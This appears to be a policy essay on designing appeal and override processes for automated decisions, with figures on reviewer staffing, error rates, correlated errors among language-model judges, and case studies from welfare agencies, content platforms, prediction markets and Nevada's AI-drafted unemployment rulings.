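The losing side will want to know whether the market used the model it promised. Running the model again may not settle this, because language models can give different answers to the same question. In the study by Wen and colleagues, GPT-4o gave the same answer all three times in only 64% of the markets, though Claude 4.5 Sonnet did in 96%. Some of the variation may have come from the models' web searches. But Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets* explains that even identical inputs can produce different answers, because the chips don't always finish their calculations in the same order.

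This lets an operator cheat. If a model gives the wrong answer in 5% of runs, an operator who secretly runs it 20 times has about a 64% chance of getting that answer at least once, and could then publish only that run.

Engineers can make a model's output repeatable by standardising the chips and software. Bankless reports that a company called EigenAI got identical results in all 10,000 of its test runs. Delphi also offers a repeatable option, but market creators can choose faster models that outsiders can't check in the same way. Anyone repeating a run would also need the original evidence, since a web page may have changed. Repeatability protects people against a dishonest operator but not against a wrong answer, because the model will repeat its mistakes.

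### Thresholds for people who never agreed to them

Gensyn suggests that its analysis could apply to other automated judgements, including content moderation appeals. It fits welfare benefits poorly, because people who depend on benefits have not consented to the process as traders have. Hall says of traders, "If they don't like the setup, they don't trade." That consent, as in arbitration between companies, is a large part of what makes a nearly final answer fair.

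The formula also gives equal weight to leaving a wrong answer in place and overturning a right one. If the first is *k* times as harmful, the two terms are equal when (1 − ε)(1 − α) = *k*εα, so the best threshold becomes (1 − ε) ÷ (1 − ε + *k*ε). With a 5% error rate, the threshold falls from 95% to about 79% if *k* is 5, and to 50% if *k* is 19. Wrongly leaving someone without help to eat or get out of bed could easily be 19 times as bad as paying for some care she didn't need.

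The requirement that nobody with a stake can influence the first answer isn't met either. A welfare agency usually chooses the formula, and it saves money when claims are denied. On Gensyn's own analysis, that removes the justification for a high threshold.

Requiring a panel to be unanimous has a similar effect in benefit appeals, which don't go to token holders. Suppose 1,000 people appeal and half of them received a wrong decision. Three reviewers hear each case, and each independently judges it correctly 90% of the time. If two votes are enough to overturn a decision, the panels leave about 14 wrong decisions in place and overturn about 14 right ones. If all three must agree, they overturn almost no right decisions but leave about 136 wrong ones in place. Under the unanimity rule, an agency could also block every correction by influencing one reviewer on each panel.

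Hall's idea of letting people change only future rules would also hurt claimants more than traders. *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win?* (Mealha, 2026) reports that after the suspicious temperature readings in Paris, Polymarket switched to a sensor at another airport but did not cancel the earlier contracts or refund the bets. A regular trader at least benefits from the better sensor in later bets, whereas a man with motor neurone disease may not live long enough to benefit from a better formula.

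If an agency kept the exact version of the model and the evidence it used, a claimant's lawyer could correct one fact and run the case again. If several models disagreed about a case, the agency could also send it to an official before cutting anyone's benefits. That wouldn't protect someone with a rare condition if all the models made the same mistake, so she would still need to be able to appeal when the models agreed.

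## How should an appeal and override process be built?

Suppose an agency uses software to make 100,000 benefit determinations a year. The software refuses a claim or cuts a payment in 20,000 of them, and 2,000 of those results are wrong. Half of the people with a wrong result appeal, and so do 10% of the other 18,000, so the agency receives 2,800 appeals. These are illustrative figures, and a real agency could substitute its own. If a full-time employee has 1,500 hours a year for casework, the agency could run this process with about eight people:

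| Stage | Who decides | What they see | What they may order | Deadline | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice and reasons | Software writes the notice; a caseworker answers questions | The facts, rule and calculation | Correction of an obviously wrong fact | 30 days before a cut | 1 |
| Continued payment | Nobody; it follows from a timely appeal | The date of the appeal | The old payment continues | Same day | 0 |
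| First review | An officer from a separate division | The file and new evidence, then the software's result | A new decision | 30 days | 3 |
| Independent review | A tribunal member | All of that, plus the code and its test results | A new decision, or an exception to the formula | 60 days | 2 |
| Reopening | A correction unit: one analyst, one lawyer | Every determination that used the same rule | Recalculation, back pay, suspension of the rule | 30 days to decide, 90 to repay | 2 |

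### From notice to reopening

The notice should show which facts counted and how they produced the result, like the worksheet that would have helped Bradley Ledgerwood in Arkansas. If a quarter of the 20,000 people call for 15 minutes each, answering them takes 1,250 hours. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests that AI could also tell people what evidence would strengthen their appeal, which would help those who can't afford a lawyer. The paper warns that an explanation must give the real reasons, because an agency could use invented ones to discourage appeals. An agency with fixed-rule software can reduce this risk by printing the actual calculation and using AI only to put it into plain language.

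Continuing payments is the most expensive part of the process. Suppose half of the appeals are about cuts to existing payments, and the average cut is $400 a month. Paying the old amount until the last review ends would cost about $760,000 a year, with roughly $500,000 going to people whose cuts were right. The agency should write off that $500,000, except where the person lied, so that the risk of debt doesn't deter appeals. But this gives everyone whose payments are cut a reason to appeal. If all 10,000 of them appealed just to get an extra month at the old amount, it would cost $4 million, and every month of delay would add another $4 million. People refused a new claim have no payment to continue, so reviewers should take their cases first.

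At 90 minutes a case, the first reviews take 4,200 hours. Suppose the officers correct 70% of the wrong results (700 cases) and mistakenly change 5% of the right ones (90 cases). About 490 of the people they turn down then go to the tribunal. Of these, 150 have a wrong result, and the tribunal corrects 120 of them. A hearing and written decision take six hours on average.

Tribunal members need to see more than the claimant's file. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that reviewers should have guaranteed access to material about the model or system when an individual decision depends on it. The tribunal also needs the power to make an exception if the formula ignores a real need, such as night-time seizures. A finance ministry would object that this brings discretion back. But if the tribunal made an exception in a tenth of its cases, it would affect 49 people a year, or more if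 reopening extended the exception to others.

After both reviews, 1,180 of the 2,000 wrong results still stand, mostly because 1,000 people never appealed. Reopening is the only stage that can help many of those people. If one coding fault caused 400 of the wrong results, appeals would correct about 164, and the correction unit could find the other 236 by rerunning the program. But someone has to look for such faults first. In Britain, JUSTICE's *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* found no apparent process at the benefits department for learning why appeals so often succeeded.

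### Reading the file first and giving reasons

The first reviewer should read the file and write down a provisional answer before seeing the software's result. *First Impressions* (2026) gives indirect evidence for this, from a study of shoppers who saw customer reviews and an AI summary of them. The summary influenced shoppers most when they saw it first, particularly if it was negative. When they saw it after the reviews, it often didn't change their opinion.

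*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports an experiment with 290 people that compared a system that recommended an answer with one built around hypotheses. People performed equally well with both, but a recommendation made them settle for less evidence, which changed the kinds of mistakes they made. Experts were as susceptible to this effect as novices.

Ten extra minutes per appeal would take 467 hours a year. But a reviewer who has already decided may ignore the software when it is right, as the shoppers ignored late summaries. The agency can check for this by recording each reviewer's provisional and final answers. If reviewers almost never change their answers, even when the software later proves right, showing them its result wastes their time.

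Reviewers should also give reasons when they agree with the software, so that agreeing isn't the quicker choice, as it seems to be with Britain's immigration tool. At six minutes for each of the 2,010 appeals that the first reviewers reject, this would take about 200 hours. There is little direct evidence that giving reasons improves decisions, and reviewers could paste in the same paragraph every time or have a chatbot write the reasons. Asking them to cite the page of the file that best supports the result, and the best evidence against it, would make that harder.

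### Testing and assigning reviewers

An agency can test whether its reviewers notice errors by giving them files with known mistakes. It could take closed cases in which the right answer is now clear, remove the names, and mix the files with live appeals. If each of the three officers got 100 test files a year, half of them with a wrong result, the tests would take 450 hours. An officer who caught 35 of the 50 wrong results would score 70%, give or take 13 percentage points. That is precise enough to identify an officer who catches 20%, but not to rank two competent ones.

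Tests could make officers so suspicious that they start changing correct results. Half of the test files should therefore contain no mistakes, and the agency should score officers on both halves. It should use the scores mainly for training, since officers whose jobs depend on their scores will put more effort into spotting the tests than into helping claimants.

Software should assign live appeals at random. Each officer would get about 930, so if one reversed 15% and the others 35%, differences between their cases would be very unlikely to explain the gap. Random assignment also stops a manager from sending a friend's case to a generous reviewer. It costs the agency almost nothing, but a case about a rare disease may go to an officer who has never heard of the disease. The agency could choose at random among officers with the relevant training, although with three officers it may have only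 two to choose from.

Nobody should review a case if they took part in the decision, know the claimant or earn more when the agency saves money. Polymarket's disputes show this danger most clearly, because people vote on bets they hold. A small agency may run out of eligible reviewers and have to borrow some from a neighbouring agency.

### Changes that leave the person worse off

An appeal can reveal that someone was being paid too much. A woman who disputes a cut to her care payment might mention a pension that the agency didn't know about. If the reviewer can then reduce the payment further, her friends may decide that appealing is too risky.

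A reviewer should therefore need clear evidence and a second officer's agreement before making a result worse. The woman should have a chance to respond or withdraw her appeal, and any reduction should apply only from then on. A change in her favour should need only one officer who thinks she is more likely than not to be right. This fits the earlier calculation about voting thresholds, in which a wrongful refusal should be easier to correct the more harm it does.

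If 5% of the people who appeal receive $100 a month too much, leaving those overpayments in place costs $168,000 a year. In a programme with a fixed budget, that money comes from other claimants, who may be just as poor. The agency can limit the loss by issuing a new determination later, with its own notice and right of appeal. Nobody knows how many people don't appeal because they fear a worse result, so the agency should ask a sample of those who didn't appeal why they didn't.

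### A public log of overrides

The log should record every change to a determination, along with the rule involved, the reason, who requested the change and whether anyone had appealed. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* similarly calls for a public register of appeals, their outcomes and any rules that changed as a result. With such a log, patients whom organ procurement organisations skipped could at least have found out that someone had departed from the list.

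The agency's two levels of review would produce about 930 entries a year, which would take 93 hours at six minutes each. The risk to privacy is more serious, because an entry such as "wheelchair user, aged 34, extra night care" may identify someone in a small town. The log should give the ground for the change but not the diagnosis, and the agency could combine entries from places with few claimants.

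Publicity might also make officials timid. An official who restores a payment to someone who later turns out to be a fraudster may end up in a newspaper, while one who refuses a deserving person probably won't. Logging refused override requests as well as granted ones would make it harder for officials to avoid scrutiny by doing nothing.

### Checking decisions that nobody contests

*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), which is about content moderation, distinguishes estimating an error rate from setting a lower limit on it. Appeals can't provide an estimate, but each reversal is a mistake the platform has admitted, so the total is a minimum. In the benefit agency example, the 927 reversals mean that the agency has admitted mistakes in at least 4.6% of its adverse decisions, while the true error rate is 10%. A reversal also doesn't prove that the original decision was wrong, since 107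 of the 927 were themselves mistakes.

To estimate the rest, the agency should audit a random sample of uncontested decisions. In a sample of 1,000 from the 17,200 uncontested refusals and cuts, auditors would expect to find about 58 wrong decisions (5.8%), with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. At 90 minutes per decision, the audit would need one full-time auditor and take about 26 hours for every mistake found, so it is better suited to measuring the error rate than to finding individual mistakes.

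AI may find some errors much more cheaply before the notice goes out. In *The Spectrum of AI Integration*, Martin, Surani and colleagues (2024) rank uses of AI in benefit decisions by their likely influence on the result. Checking a draft decision for mistakes ranks well below flagging a claimant for suspected fraud or deciding the claim, so they think it needs fewer safeguards. They also recommend regular random audits of AI output. The US Social Security Administration already uses AI to help flag possible errors in disability decisions, according to *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026).

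The best cost estimate comes from a simulation of food assistance payments in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026). In the simulation, a hypothetical language model compares each decision with the documents in the file and flags discrepancies, such as a caseworker entering $2,400 when the payslip showed $1,400. A reviewer would then spend five minutes checking that one point. A risk score, by contrast, indicates that a case is likely to contain an error but not where. Achieving the same result cost about seven times as much with risk scores alone as with risk scores and AI flags combined.

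Chohlas-Wood assumed that the AI would flag 80% of the errors visible in a file, that 80% of its flags would be right, and that reviewers would then correct 80% of the real errors they checked. If half of the agency's 2,000 wrong results were visible in the file, the AI would raise 1,000 flags. Checking them would take 83 hours and correct 640 wrong results, while the first reviewers need 4,200 hours to correct 700.

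Those percentages may be too optimistic. Nobody has measured whether a real system reaches them, and such a system couldn't find income that a claimant never mentioned or a need that the form doesn't ask about. The simulation also doesn't test wrongful refusals, because its data cover only households that received benefits. From October 2027, states with payment error rates of 6% or more must pay part of the cost of the benefits. That gives them a strong reason to check payments but not refusals, although Martin and colleagues report that nearly half of refusals in 2022 were wrong or lacked proper notice. The agency should first test the AI on a few hundred closed refusals.

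### Fixed budgets and the power to suspend

The tribunal's rulings will sometimes cost the government money, so the government shouldn't be able to cut the tribunal's budget in response. A law could set the tribunal's funding for five years and give members a single six-year term, so that they don't need to please a minister to be reappointed. By contrast, Meta's Oversight Board relies on the company it criticises to fund it after 2028.

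But a fixed sum would fail in a crisis. Nevada's weekly unemployment claims rose from about 20,000 to 200,000 when the pandemic began, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025). The law should instead fix an amount per appeal, so that funding rises with demand. Secure funding also protects a lazy tribunal, but publishing the tribunal's delays and test results would put some pressure on it without letting the government punish it for particular rulings.

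The last measure is to suspend a rule automatically when unusually many appeals against it succeed. In the example, first reviewers normally reverse 28% of appeals, so they should reverse about 11 of 40 appeals against the same rule. If nothing unusual is going on, the chance of 20 or more reversals is roughly one in 380. With 2,800 appeals, the agency can check 70 such groups a year, so a threshold of 20 would cause a false alarm about once every five years. After any alarm, the software would stop applying that rule for 30 days, and staff would decide the cases by hand while the correction unit looked for a fault. If the rule affected 1,000 people a year, staff would have about 82 cases to decide, or 123 hours of work at 90 minutes each.

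A similar brake could have stopped the removals of the Colombian police cartoon. However, managers may press reviewers to reverse fewer decisions to avoid triggering it, which would be another reason to keep first reviewers in a separate division. A campaign group could also organise appeals against a rule it dislikes, but reviewers would still have to uphold them.

These measures would need about two more people, bringing the total to ten. At $100,000 per person, the whole process would cost about $10 per determination, plus the continued payments.

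### Can a second AI hear the appeal?

A second AI could answer every appeal within minutes, but it is a useful check only if it makes different mistakes from the first AI, and language models tend to make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random guessing would give 33%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies made them.

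A panel of models helps less than its size suggests. If *k* models have an average error correlation of *φ*, they provide about as much information as this many independent ones:

*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured a correlation of 0.391 among nine models from seven families, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, measured against the majority view of 100 people. Panels of people were worth roughly twice as many independent votes.

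Newer models are more accurate, but their errors can be even more similar. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. A panel of 11 strong and weak models was equivalent to 3.8. The panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than the three strong models' majority vote on one test (91.5% against 93.3%) and more accurate on another (71.3% against 68.0%).

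The value of a second AI for appeals depends on how often it would repeat the first one's mistakes. If both are wrong 8% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, the second would repeat a mistake about 60% of the time (0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92), compared with 8% if their errors were independent. It would therefore correct about 400 of the 1,000 wrong results that people appealed, while the human officers in the example would correct 700. It would wrongly change about 3.5% of the correct results, compared with 5% for the officers.

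These correlations come from test questions, and an appeal would probably go better because the claimant can add evidence that the first AI didn't have. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found less repetition, with language models repeating 44–47% of the errors made by a different kind of model. If their errors had been independent, they would have repeated 26%.

A second model can still be useful. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of AI-written code and text. Two reviews by the model that wrote the pieces found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another found 56.7%. The second model may simply have been better at the task, because two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair.

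The agency could therefore let a second AI grant appeals but not reject them. Based on the figures above, it would grant about 460 of the 2,800 appeals within minutes, roughly 60 of them by mistake. Officers would decide the rest without seeing the AI's assessment. People might learn which phrases make the AI more likely to grant an appeal, so the agency should audit a sample of the appeals the AI grants. A person should make any final refusal, because a person can ask the claimant a question that neither AI raised.

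### Nevada's AI-drafted appeal rulings

Nevada has gone further by having AI draft rulings against claimants as well as for them. In August 2024 the state approved a contract with Google for a tool to help decide unemployment appeals. According to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, a referee still holds the hearing. The AI then reviews the evidence and the law and drafts a ruling, which the referee must approve. The tool draws on a database of state unemployment law and previous appeals, according to Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*. This should help it apply the law consistently, but it could also repeat old mistakes.

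Early reports were very positive. Route Fifty reported in May 2025 that officials said the tool had made the process four times faster. A month later, CDO Magazine's *Nevada Uses AI to Slash Unemployment Claims Backlog* (2025) put its accuracy at 99.99%. Nevada DETR's own award entry, *Transforming Public Service* (2025), claimed that decisions took up to 75% less time but gave no accuracy figure.

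In 2026, The Nevada Independent reported that the agency was only then about to start using the tool, because poor accuracy had delayed it. In tests on old appeals, the tool had sometimes cited the wrong law or missed documents. The agency's director said staff had fixed both problems. The earlier claims of faster decisions therefore probably came from tests, and the 99.99% figure is hard to reconcile with the delay.

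The contract requires the AI's decisions to be correct, as judged by state workers, nine times out of ten. If the AI drafted 10,000 rulings a year at that standard, referees would have to find 1,000 wrong ones. A 10% error rate might still be better than referees would achieve alone. Magesh and colleagues cite estimates that 20–40% of decisions in a federal workers' compensation system are wrong, though that is a different programme. Neither the award entry nor The Nevada Independent reports how often referees change the drafts.

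With AI, a ruling takes 15 to 35 minutes, including about five for the AI and 10 to 30 for the human check. Without AI, it takes anywhere from ten minutes to several hours. The tool could therefore save a lot of time on a complicated case but add some to a simple one.

In The Nevada Independent's *Wrong answers, faster*, the consultant Bryan Driscoll argues that a referee who keeps rejecting drafts will look like a bottleneck in a system designed for speed. He also objects that claimants can't opt out and may not know that AI is involved. Nevada could test the first criticism by having some referees decide before they see the draft, then comparing their rulings with those of referees who see it first.

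A trial in Colorado shows why before-and-after comparisons aren't enough. Magesh and colleagues gave eight unemployment adjudicators 200 old claims and had them write follow-up questions to workers and employers, with AI help in some weeks and without it in others. All eight said the AI was useful. Quality reviewers, who didn't know who had written what, also compared the AI's own questions with those the state had originally sent. They preferred the AI's in 54% of comparisons and the state's in 31%.

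But the adjudicators did just as well without the AI. Reviewers preferred the adjudicators' unaided questions to the originals 56% of the time, and AI help saved only four seconds on average. The adjudicators may have been unusually good, or may have taken more care because they were in a trial. If Colorado had compared AI-assisted work only with its old records, it would have credited the AI with an improvement that came from something else. The AI did seem to help two adjudicators whose unaided work was weaker, so it may be most useful for new staff.

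### The same process on a platform

A platform can't copy the rule about continued payment, because leaving a threatening post up during an appeal could do serious harm. It could instead restrict the account temporarily and have a person review the case before any permanent ban. In *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review*, Skeadas, Ferentinos and colleagues recommend this for established accounts that people run themselves. They exclude accounts that software creates in bulk, because one person can script hundreds a second, which would overwhelm any human review.

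Rules that make it harder to change a result against the person who appealed also stop making sense when the result can harm someone else. A welfare appeal is mainly between a claimant and an agency, but restoring an account can expose another person to abuse. The person who reported a post should therefore have the same right of appeal as the person who wrote it, and neither should automatically get the benefit of the doubt.

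A platform can reopen decisions about an image more easily because it can find every copy at once. Platforms often don't send outside settlement bodies the disputed content. To safeguard independent review, a platform should store a sealed copy of anything it removes and release it automatically to the settlement body if the user appeals there.

Having a person review each appeal first may cost less than platforms suggest. If a platform removed 10 million posts a year and users appealed 5% of the removals, spending three minutes on each appeal would take 25,000 hours a year, or about 17 full-time staff. The platform would need more staff to cover many languages and time zones, and far more if bots could appeal. The agency's test files and random audits would work here with little change.

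### The same process for a payout contract

In a prediction market, the review has to finish before the contract pays anyone, because an anonymous winner can move the money where it can't be recovered. Holding $1 million for a week at 5% interest costs the winners about $960, which is small compared with the loss from paying the wrong side. There is also no reason to favour the person who appeals, since every dollar one trader wrongly loses goes to another.

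Barring people with a stake is harder in a prediction market than in a benefit agency, because a voter can bet through a second anonymous account. The market could instead choose at random from a list of named experts who agree not to bet. A 0.1% fee on $200 million in trading volume would raise $200,000 to pay them. The operator should set aside the fee and fix the experts' terms before betting opens, so nobody can reward or punish them for a ruling.

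Reopening old cases is mostly impossible without a fund to compensate the losers, so if several markets rely on the same faulty source, the brake should hold payouts in all of them as well as stop new bets. The rules must also establish in advance that reviewers can reject a source that someone has tampered with. Voters in the Paris temperature market lacked this power.
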